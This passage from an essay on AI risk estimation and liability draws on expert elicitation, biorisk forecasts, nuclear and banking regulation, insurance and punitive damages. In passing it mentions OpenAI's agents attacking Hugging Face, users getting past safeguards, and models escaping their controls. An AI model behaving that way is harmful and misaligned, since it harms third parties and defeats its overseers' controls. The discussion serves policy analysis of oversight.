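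Even a sound bound on the success rate per attempt doesn't limit the total harm. If criminals make 100,000 attempts a year and 1 in 10,000 works, about ten succeed each year. Estimating the harm then requires estimating what the criminals do after those successes.

Fixing problems as they appear helps less and less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, engineers repaired a command-and-control program after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the expected running time before the next failure grew by a factor of 3.7, but total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. The engineers had found the common faults early, and the remaining ones rarely caused failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault. When a developer retrains a model to block a newly discovered trick, the clean results from earlier tests strictly apply only to the previous version.

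Engineers in other fields get around these limits with evidence that doesn't depend on counting failures. They can build in a margin, since a beam that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, and they can keep a design simple and change it only a little at a time. Feakins and colleagues have this kind of evidence in mind when they compare AI models with aircraft engines. But software has no simple equivalent of load, and a model that refuses a blunt request may agree to a slightly different one. A new frontier model is also rarely a small change to a simple design. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence would justify stronger claims, but that those claims would still often fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

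They thought this left three honest options: deploy the system with limited confidence, don't deploy it, or set a less demanding target and admit that doing so is a political decision about acceptable risk.

### Wrong inputs and wrong models

Nobody can observe the yearly risk directly, so analysts estimate it from its parts. The estimate can be wrong because an input is wrong or because the model leaves out something important.

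Suppose a developer protects a model with two safeguards, a filter on incoming requests and training to refuse dangerous ones. Tests suggest that each fails on 1 dangerous request in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the true rates are 1 in 50, the combined rate is 1 in 2,500, four times higher. This is an input error, and more testing would probably reveal it.

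The multiplication also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If half of the requests that get past the filter also get past the training, the combined failure rate is 1 in 200, which is 50 times worse than the first estimate, even though the failure rates for each safeguard were right. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program in the hope that they would fail on different inputs. Having several versions improved reliability, but much less than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. A request in an obscure language could well defeat both the filter and the training.

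Analysts usually express uncertainty as a range around each input. Even if every range is correct, the final range can exclude the true value if the model has the wrong structure. A narrow but wrong range is more worrying for a contract than a wide one, because it would give both parties false confidence.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how a risk model can miss a route to harm. A model of criminal misuse starts by counting criminals, and no criminals were involved in that attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with attacks that don't happen yet. If no amateur hackers currently attack uranium-processing plants, the starting number of attackers is zero. Multiplying zero by any amount of help from AI still gives zero, so the analyst has to make up a starting number.

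### Nine scenarios and a panel of experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that because AI risks lack historical precedents, the first estimates must rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' judgements. The paper points out that the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses this technique for power plants.

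Murray and colleagues used it to build one of the most detailed public models of AI risk. They defined nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied four quantities:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raised all four quantities by half, the loss would be about $506 million. Because the quantities are multiplied together, modest changes or errors in each can make a large difference to the estimate.

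To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues linked these quantities to tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Experts judged, for example, how much more often a ransomware attack would succeed if the attacker had an AI system that could solve a particular task. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. Each expert gave a best guess and a range for every question, discussed the answers with the others, and then revised them. The panel covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because that scenario alone needed 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts.

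The estimated loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decrease partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools might hinder attackers but also gave narrower ranges than the original data justified. So even whether AI appears to raise or lower losses may depend partly on the method.

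In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human and simulated experts agreed fairly well on probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Their estimates were so skewed by a few very high possibilities that the average lay above the middle half of the distribution. A court that used the median would therefore reach a much lower figure than one that used the average.

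The models also leave out most of what defenders might do in response, and they handle rare, extreme losses poorly. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. That is useful, but it doesn't make the numbers suitable for deciding who pays for an attack.

The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked experts and superforecasters for the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the 46 experts:

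| Assumption | Median yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

In the middle two rows, helping half of all non-experts make influenza sounds far more dangerous than doing well on a written test, yet the experts gave it a slightly lower risk. The difference is small and may mean nothing, but a regulator shouldn't treat either figure as a measurement.

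Most of the participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. But the median in Parry and colleagues' later survey was 0.3% again. The two surveys had different forecasters and defined a major outbreak differently, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do suggest that people revise their estimates less than they say they will.

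### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Some inputs can come from experiments instead of opinions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to complete tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. They randomly chose 77 participants to get access to both the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 got only the internet.

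The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes, the main measure was unlikely to detect a modest effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined results from all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. But the AI models often produced wrong DNA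 sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Suppose a safety case put the yearly chance of a successful attack by a novice without AI at 1 in 10,000 and multiplied it by this uplift. The resulting estimate would range from 0.74 to 2.62 in 10,000, a factor of about 3.5. That is much smaller than the forecasters' factor of 200, so even a perfect measurement of the uplift wouldn't resolve most of the disagreement about the overall risk. The trial couldn't measure how many people would want to make a weapon, whether they could buy the materials (the researchers supplied these), or whether they could spread the result.

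The AI models in the study also date from mid-2025. Newer models may help novices more, and a developer that cited the 1.42 figure for a model released in late 2026 would be relying on a study of different models. A large trial with newer models would take months, and the developer might have replaced those models by the time it finished.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict this trial before they saw the results. The median prediction was that 27% of the group with AI would finish the three core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, predicting 40%, and superforecasters did best, predicting 16%, although these groups of forecasters were small. A regulator would naturally ask virologists because they know how the work is done, but that knowledge may be one reason they overestimate beginners.

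Learning the result changed the forecasters' estimates of a major outbreak surprisingly little. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again didn't change their figure. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely, they only roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, to 0.7%. They may have thought, reasonably, that novices' skill is a small part of the danger. Their answers also moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They may have been learning, but people who see what a group thinks tend to move towards it whether or not the group is right.

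### "Very low" and "low"

Developers often avoid these problems by rating risk in words instead of numbers. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that the model might pursue aims its developer didn't intend, as "very low". It rated the risk as "low" for the later Opus 5.5. Readers can tell from this that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

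Other organisations that use such words define them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, calls an outcome "very unlikely" if its probability is from 0 to 10%. That range makes sense for a rainfall forecast, but a 9% chance of a catastrophe would alarm nearly everyone.

A verbal grade could still show a court that the company considered the risk before release and what it concluded. If the grade got worse between two models, an injured person's lawyer could ask what the company had learned and which safeguards it had added in response. A jury can judge the answer without a numerical estimate. The reasons behind the grade would matter more than the grade, particularly if the company's own staff had disputed them.

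A verbal grade is of little use for deciding whether a precaution was worth its cost. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat decision, later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would have halved the chance of a $10 billion disaster:

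| What "very low" turns out to mean | Expected loss the safeguard would have prevented | Was leaving it out careless? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | Yes |

Courts seldom do this calculation, but they weigh the same factors. Both sides in a lawsuit could cite the same system card to argue for opposite verdicts.

A verbal grade such as "very low" is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, because a single accident can happen even when the risk is very low. A single numerical forecast of a catastrophe has the same problem. But a developer could also forecast more frequent events, such as how many times a month somebody will get past its safeguards, and outsiders could check those forecasts against the record. If they were consistently wrong, the developer's estimates of catastrophic risk would deserve less trust.

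A figure such as 0.003% looks as though somebody measured it, and a jury might trust it more than it deserves, which is a reason to describe the risk in words instead. A wide range with reasons would be more honest than either words or a single figure. If a developer wrote "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, mainly because we don't know how many people will try", a court could see how uncertain the developer was and why.

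### How nuclear regulators used a doubtful number

Nuclear regulators have had to deal with a precise-looking estimate of a rare disaster since 1975, when the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, which estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting past ones, so they worked it out from the ways a reactor's parts could fail. They started with a fault such as a broken pipe and followed what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. For each system, they worked out which combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes could disable it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to collect data on them. AI developers have few parts with failure rates that are known as well.

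The study's summary put the chance that an accident at any of 100 American reactors would kill 1,000 people at about one in a million per year, roughly the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many. Critics objected, among other things, that this figure counted only early deaths and left out the cancers that would follow.

The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were sparse, some of the statistics were poor, and the analysts had struggled to account for single causes that disable several systems at once. The example of the filter and the refusal training has the same weakness. Yet the group thought that the basic method was sound and that the NRC should use it more.

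In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had been more useful for identifying sources of risk than for estimating the total. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated.

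We can now roughly check the study's estimate against the operating record. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for around 14,500 reactor-years, and five had at least partly melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, or seven times the study's estimate. The comparison is a little unfair because the study examined only two American plants, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Even this limited evidence took more than 30 years and three accidents to accumulate.

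The NRC kept using such estimates, but for narrower purposes. From 1988 it asked operators to look for weaknesses in their own plants, which most did with the same kind of analysis. Its new study of five plants, published in 1990, relied openly on expert judgement and showed much more of the uncertainty. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using risk estimates to complement its traditional engineering rules, which stayed in force. Under guidance from 1998, an operator that wants to change its plant can argue that the change would raise the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, which the NRC treats as very small. The operator must also show that the plant would keep adequate safety margins and backup systems, in case the estimate is wrong.

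An AI regulator could use the models by Murray and colleagues in a similar way, to compare two safeguards or to decide which input to measure next. Many errors in these models affect both sides of such a comparison and partly cancel out, although a missing route to harm might affect only one. Errors don't cancel this way in a claim that an AI system's total risk is below one in ten million.

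## Rules for agreements that rest on uncertain estimates

Supervisors have let banks estimate their own risks and have used those estimates to set the banks' legal capital requirements. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which a bank can lose without failing to repay its depositors. Riskier business requires more capital, and holding less capital usually raises the return to shareholders, so banks have a reason to underestimate their risks. AI developers would have a similar reason if their obligations depended on their own estimates.

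The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from major economies, writes international standards that each country puts into its own law. Since the 1990s it has accepted banks' models of trading losses. It later accepted models of losses from fraud, lawsuits and other operational failures, but decided within about a decade to stop accepting them. Nobody could check these models against actual results the way supervisors could check the trading models.

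### Two or three bad days a year

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies can use its own model to estimate its market risk, meaning what it could lose if prices move. Each day the model produces a figure that losses should exceed only 1% of the time. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day counts as an exception. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days (250 × 0.01).

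Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank must report a year of this backtesting before its supervisor approves the model. Afterwards, the number of exceptions in the last 12 months determines a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
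| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

If the model gives a basic capital figure of $100 million, a bank with three exceptions needs roughly $150 million and one with seven needs $183 million. In the red zone the supervisor can also ban the model.

The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions. The higher count applies, so lucky trades during the day can't hide a poor estimate. Any day the bank can't produce a figure normally counts as an exception, and the bank must explain every exception in writing. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use the regulators' standard formula instead of its model.

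The test is fairly weak, as the Basel Committee admitted when introducing it. The probabilities in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) imply that an accurate model will have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years by chance. A model whose figure is so low that losses exceed it on 3% of days will still be in the green zone in about 13% of years. Any single pass mark would either reject too many good models or accept too many bad ones. The committee therefore created a middle zone, where supervisors ask for more information and the capital requirement rises in steps. It considered a clear but imperfect rule better than judgement alone.

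### The loss that comes once in a thousand years

Operational risk is the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events such as fires. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* let a bank estimate these losses with its own model. The estimate had to meet a standard comparable to the loss the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000.

A supervisor monitored the model for a period before the bank could use it. The bank needed independent risk staff, regular audits and at least five years of its own loss data, though three years was enough at first. The committee did not specify the statistical method, so supervisors approved the way the bank worked and let its model produce the number. An AI regulator would be doing something similar if it agreed a method and then relied on the developer's estimate.

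A supervisor would have to wait 2,500 years to expect 2.5 exceptions from such a model. Until then, even a badly wrong model would probably look fine, as would a developer's badly wrong claim about catastrophes.

Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015) explain in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* how banks, many with 10 or 15 years of data, got a thousand-year figure. The banks fitted a curve to their known losses and extended it far beyond the largest one. The far end of the curve depends heavily on one or two very large losses, so a small change in the data can change the answer enormously. For one type of loss at one American bank, capital estimates of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion fitted the data about equally well.

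Banks also had to use data on other banks' losses. A bank uninvolved in the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could see its capital requirement rise because other banks were fined. Improving its own controls did much less to lower the requirement. American supervisors were wary of giving credit for better controls, because banks could easily overrate their own. Ames and colleagues say this gave banks too little reason to improve their controls. Two of them worked for a consultancy and the third advised a large bank, so they may have been sympathetic to the industry, but the Basel Committee also lost confidence in the models.

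In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed removing banks' own models for operational risk. It called the modelling "unduly complex" and said it had led to excessive variation between banks and left some with too little capital. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that the lack of comparability had "eroded confidence" in banks' capital ratios. In 2017 the committee finalised the replacement, a standard formula based on a bank's accounts and past losses.

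*Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that some practitioners called this a "tantrum-like reaction" that the evidence didn't support. Another Risk.net article, *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, reports that banks would keep their models for supervisors' separate review of each bank's particular risks. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a model can help a bank find its weak points even if its total estimate is unreliable.

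### Seventeen answers for one portfolio

Even models that supervisors can backtest may produce widely different estimates. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 17 banks in nine jurisdictions calculated the market risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. Supervisors had approved all the models, yet the capital requirement for the most diversified portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million across the banks.

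Supervisors were using different multipliers, but giving every bank the same one did not change this range. The committee also recalculated the daily loss estimates with the same length of data and statistical conventions, which removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in how the banks had calculated the portfolios' past profits and losses.

*Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review* reports that in an earlier round with 15 banks, some banks' figures were 3% of the median and others were more than 2,500% of it. The committee warns that such exercises show how far models could differ, not how far banks' actual requirements do. It also wants to keep some of the variety, because banks that all used the same model could all make the same mistake. An AI regulator that made every developer use one test would run that risk too.

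The committee's main response to this variation was the output floor. Banks calculate their capital requirements from risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank that uses its own models must now also apply the regulators' standard formulas, and its total can't fall below 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. At the 6% minimum for Tier 1 capital, the higher-quality kind, its requirement rises from $3.6 billion to $4.35 billion.

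Better Regulation's *Output floor* (2017) reproduces the Basel Committee's reasons for the floor, which were to reduce excessive variation and make banks easier to compare. Disagreement over the level delayed the whole package by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The committee's *Transitional arrangements* start the floor at 50% in 2023 and raise it gradually. Banks with unusually safe assets can fairly complain that the standard formulas are crude and may make them hold more capital than they need. But a supervisor who can't tell whether a bank is safe or just optimistic about its risks has to accept some errors of this kind.

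### What an AI regulator could borrow

An AI agreement could use the top of a range of estimates instead of the middle. Suppose a developer and a regulator agree that a model may be deployed if its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. The developer's best estimate is 1 in 30,000, but the plausible range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The model would pass on the best estimate, but if the agreement uses the upper bound, it fails, and the developer has a reason to add safeguards or do research that narrows the range.

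It could also narrow the range on paper by choosing more confident experts. An upper bound is harder to manipulate when it is based on counts, such as how many of thousands of attempted attacks succeed. The thousand-year loss was also meant to be a cautious figure, and it failed because nobody could determine its value. For some models, every honest range may include an unacceptable risk. The regulator would then have to refuse permission or openly accept the risk, and neither decision would follow from the statistics.

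Minimum safeguards would work more like the output floor. Every developer above a certain size might have to protect its models from theft, monitor models that can use tools, and be able to shut them down quickly, however low its risk estimate was. This would cost some developers money for little benefit. But the minimum must not depend on the developer's own estimate. The Basel Committee found that a floor might not reduce variation if banks' models supply its inputs. A rule that requires strong security only for models the developer rates as high-risk would have the same flaw.

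Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would tie developers' costs more directly to risk estimates. Developers would buy permits for the computing power used in large training runs, and would need fewer if independent evaluations showed lower risk. Christoph compares this to bank capital and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. The experience of the 17 banks suggests two competent evaluators could disagree by a factor of three, so the discount for a good evaluation should probably be limited.

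Backtesting is possible if the developer predicts something that happens often. For example, it might predict that its staff will catch more than a given number of users getting past the safeguards on only 1% of days. The regulator could then copy the banking table, requiring extra precautions after five such days in 250 and suspending the model after ten.

A developer could avoid ever exceeding its forecast by predicting 1,000 cases a day. Banks don't do this because a higher loss estimate costs them capital, so a higher forecast would have to have a downside for the developer too, such as stricter limits on who can use the model. The developer could also stay under its forecast by looking less carefully and catching fewer cases. Outside testers could check for this by secretly making, say, 100 successful attempts of their own. If staff noticed 60 of them, 18 real cases caught in a day would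 suggest a true number of about 30. As with banks, a day on which the monitoring failed should count as an exception.

Attackers share their tricks, so bad days would tend to come in runs, but the banking test assumes that each day is independent. A developer might also replace its model before collecting a year of results, so the regulator would probably have to judge the accuracy of the developer's forecasts across several successive models. Even a developer that predicted everyday misuse very well could still be wrong about catastrophes.

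Alternatively, the regulator could approve the developer's process without endorsing any number. The agreement would specify who tests the model, for how long and with what access, and would state that the regulator had not accepted the developer's estimate of the overall risk. Ames and colleagues found that meetings where bank staff imagined possible disasters were good for spotting weak controls, even though the capital figures were unstable. A developer could benefit in the same way. A court or customer might later treat approval of the process as approval of the model, so the agreement should state plainly that it is not.

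The regulator can also leave the remaining risk with the developer. The two do not have to agree on the probability of harm beforehand, because what the developer pays depends on the harm that actually occurs.

### Who carries a $100 billion risk

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage, and its yearly probability is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then somewhere between these two figures:

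- 0.000001 × $100 billion = $100,000 a year
- 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

The higher figure is 1,000 times the lower one, and the evidence may not show which is closer to the truth. The law still has to assign the loss to someone. The table covers a developer that has kept good records and would be strictly liable for the damage without special protection.

| Effect of good records | Expected yearly cost to the developer | Expected yearly cost to the victims |
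|---|---|---|
| They remove compensation | Nothing | $100,000 to $100 million |
| They remove only penalties, and the developer can pay in full | $100,000 to $100 million | Nothing |
| They remove only penalties, and the developer can pay at most $20 billion | $20,000 to $20 million | $80,000 to $80 million |

If a developer's records release it from paying compensation, other people bear all the harm from any error in its estimate. Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $20 million a year. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the spending would prevent an expected $50 million of damage each year but save the developer nothing in compensation.

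If records protect a developer only from penalties, and it still owes compensation, a developer that can pay in full has good reason to spend the $20 million to halve the risk. If it can pay at most $20 billion, halving the risk saves it only $10 million a year, and it may decide not to spend the money. Rules on compensation therefore need some way to ensure that developers can pay.

A company that really believes the lowest estimate has little reason to object to paying for the harm it causes, since it expects to pay only $100,000 a year. Weil and Arnold (2025) make a similar argument in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a Californian AI policy report. They say that liability is well suited to disputed risks because its cost depends on whether the harm happens. The company could object that it also faces legal fees and mistaken juries. Those concerns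 justify clear rules on causation and damages, but they are a weak argument for leaving victims uncompensated.

### Why paying for accurate forecasts helps little

A regulator might try to get honest estimates by rewarding accuracy. One standard way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or below, and higher is better. Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

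The method works badly for catastrophes, because nearly every year is a quiet one:

| What happens that year | Score for a forecast of 1 in a million | Score for a forecast of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | −0.000001 | −0.001 |
| A catastrophe | −13.8 | −6.9 |

Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 per year and the regulator pays $1 million per point of forecast score. In a year without a disaster, a developer that claims a risk of 1 in a million scores about 0.001 points higher than an honest one, and so earns about $1,000 more. On average, this happens in 999 years out of 1,000. Counting the rare disaster as well, honesty is worth an average of about $6,000 a year, which is too little for a large company to notice.

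The regulator could pay $1 billion per point instead. The optimistic developer would then lose an extra $6.9 billion after a catastrophe, but it would also face $100 billion of claims and might have nothing left to pay with. If a low estimate also brought lighter regulation, the developer would have another reason to understate the risk.

Scoring is much more useful for frequent events. Suppose there is a 30% chance each week that someone finds a new way around the safeguards, but the developer reports 10%. An honest forecast would score about 0.15 points more per week on average, or 8 points over a year. For the catastrophe, an honest forecast would gain only about 0.006 points a year. A regulator that wants to reward good forecasting should therefore spend its money on forecasts of precursors, such as new ways around the safeguards.

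### Insurance and guarantees

A law could require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would have its own money at stake and could charge less for a safer model, refuse a careless developer, or insist on an inspection. Weil and Arnold point out that this works only if the developer is liable. If good records removed that liability, the insurer would have little to pay for, and the premium would be low however dangerous the model was.

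The uncertainty about probability also makes insurance hard to price. For the first $1 billion of cover against the catastrophe in the example, the expected payout is between $1,000 and $1 million a year. An insurer could charge $1 million a year plus a margin. Cover for the whole $100 billion is harder to provide, because an insurer that had to pay it might go bankrupt as well. Smaller and more common harms, such as a coding tool that deletes customers' data, are easier to insure because insurers can learn from past claims.

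Banks struggled to use insurance to reduce their capital requirements, even though their losses were better understood than those from AI. The Basel rules let insurance reduce a bank's capital for operational risk by up to 20%, but in 2015 Ames and colleagues knew of no American bank that had managed to claim the reduction. Insurance policies did not divide losses into the same categories as the capital rules, and a bank had to show that the exclusions in a policy wouldn't defeat its claim. An AI law that required insurance would need to specify which harms the policy must cover, or a developer could comply with a policy that excluded the worst ones.

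A financial guarantee doesn't require the parties to agree on the probability. The developer might set aside money in a trust or get a bank to promise $5 billion to victims if the developer doesn't pay. If the bank has to pay, it can claim the money back from the developer, so the developer has more reason to be careful than it would with insurance. Similarly, American coal companies must provide bonds for restoring the land before they can get a permit to mine it.

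The legislature still has to choose the size of the guarantee. It could base this on the damage a model might do and on what large companies can afford, without claiming to know how likely that damage is. If the bank charged 1% a year, a $5 billion guarantee would cost $50 million each year. OpenAI or Google could pay that, but a new competitor might not be able to. The guarantee would cover only a twentieth of the $100 billion loss.

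### Weil's punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Weil and Arnold cite, proposes that courts impose extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay, while it still had money, for the part of a catastrophe that nobody could pay for afterwards. This would give it a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

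Suppose a certain kind of failure causes a $100 million incident with a probability of 1 in 100 per year. The same kind of failure could also cause the $100 billion catastrophe, and for simplicity nobody could pay any of that. To make the developer bear the expected cost, a court would divide the expected catastrophic loss by the chance of the smaller incident:

punitive damages = expected catastrophic loss per year ÷ yearly chance of the smaller incident

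If the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year and the punitive damages are $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion. The developer would pay this on top of $100 million in compensation. Since the incident happens about once a century, the punitive damages average $10 million a year, which matches the expected loss.

To set punitive damages, the court needs a probability that nobody knows. If estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the damages could be anything from $10 million to $10 billion. Weil and Arnold themselves argue that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. They could reply that a court acts after an incident, when it can see how the failure happened and what stopped it from getting worse. That evidence would help, but one incident is unlikely to settle a disagreement that spans a factor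 of 1,000.

A rough charge could still be better than none. A court that imposed $500 million when the right figure was $1 billion would give the developer half the proper incentive. A mistaken charge of $10 billion could bankrupt a useful company. A legislature could limit such errors by publishing a scale of charges in advance, with larger sums for incidents in which the model escaped its controls or nearly caused mass casualties.

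American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require recklessness or worse, and Weil would allow them without recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards should be ten or more times the compensation. In the example, the $1 billion award is ten times the compensation and the $10 billion award is 100 times.

Weil's proposal also conflicts with the most natural form of penalty protection, a rule that spares careful developers punitive damages, like New Jersey's rule for approved drugs. Weil uses punitive damages to make a developer pay for the risk it imposed on others, whether or not it behaved badly, so such a rule would cancel the charge in exactly the cases where he wants it. A legislature that liked both ideas could let good records protect developers from damages that punish misconduct, and create a separate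 charge for catastrophic risk that applies regardless of their records.

### When the developer can't pay, or nobody can prove the cause

Insolvency is the hardest problem for any rule that relies on payment after the harm. Insurance, guarantees and Weil's damages each reduce it, but insurance and guarantees cover only a fixed sum, and Weil's damages depend on an earlier failure that serves as a warning. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, the developer will have paid no extra damages beforehand. In the most extreme cases, there might be no working court to hear the claim. Minimum safeguards and the power to stop a deployment matter most for these risks because they don't depend on anybody paying later.

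Weil's charge could also make companies more secretive, since reporting a near miss might cost them $1 billion. Reducing the charge for companies that report promptly would help, as would charging much more for concealment, but neither would work on a company that was confident it wouldn't get caught.

Proving causation is a problem even when the developer is rich. Weil and Arnold think people will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems, unlike the damage from carbon emissions, which mix in the atmosphere. This is plausible for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can keep logs of what users asked and what the model did. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

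A criminal might plan an attack using three companies' hosted models and a downloaded one that keeps no logs. Even if investigators find every conversation, they may not be able to tell whether the attack would have failed without any one of the models. A court could divide the damages according to how much each model contributed, but with little evidence this would be close to guesswork. Agreeing in advance on what records to keep would help with the hosted models. The developer of a downloadable model may have no record of the attack, so a legislature would have to decide before release whether victims can claim from a developer when nobody can show exactly what its model did.

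## How records and reviews can be distorted

Records can help a court trace harm to a model only if the people who wrote them were candid. Many of those people have something to lose from an unwelcome finding, and so do many of the officials and reviewers who check their work.

### When writing down a risk costs more than ignoring it

In 1973, Ford staff calculated whether it was worth changing vehicles' fuel systems to prevent fires after rollovers. They expected the change to prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, according to the figures that Mother Jones (1977) published:

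- Benefit: (180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) ≈ $49.5 million
- Cost: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 ≈ $137 million

The answer depended on valuing a life at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded a victim's family for lost income. With the other figures unchanged, any value above about $690,000 would have justified the change.

The public came to associate this memo with the Ford Pinto, although the Pinto's weakness was in rear-end collisions, which the memo didn't cover. The economist Viscusi (2015) writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that lawyers still used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. People disagree about how much it influenced the *Grimshaw* verdict, but the appeals court condemned Ford for weighing lives against profits.

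*Corporate risk analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) describes an experiment on whether jurors would be more lenient towards a company that had done a better risk analysis. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, each read about a car maker that had decided against a $40 million design change that would have prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The participants then received standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up study with 206 people.

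| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the federal car-safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
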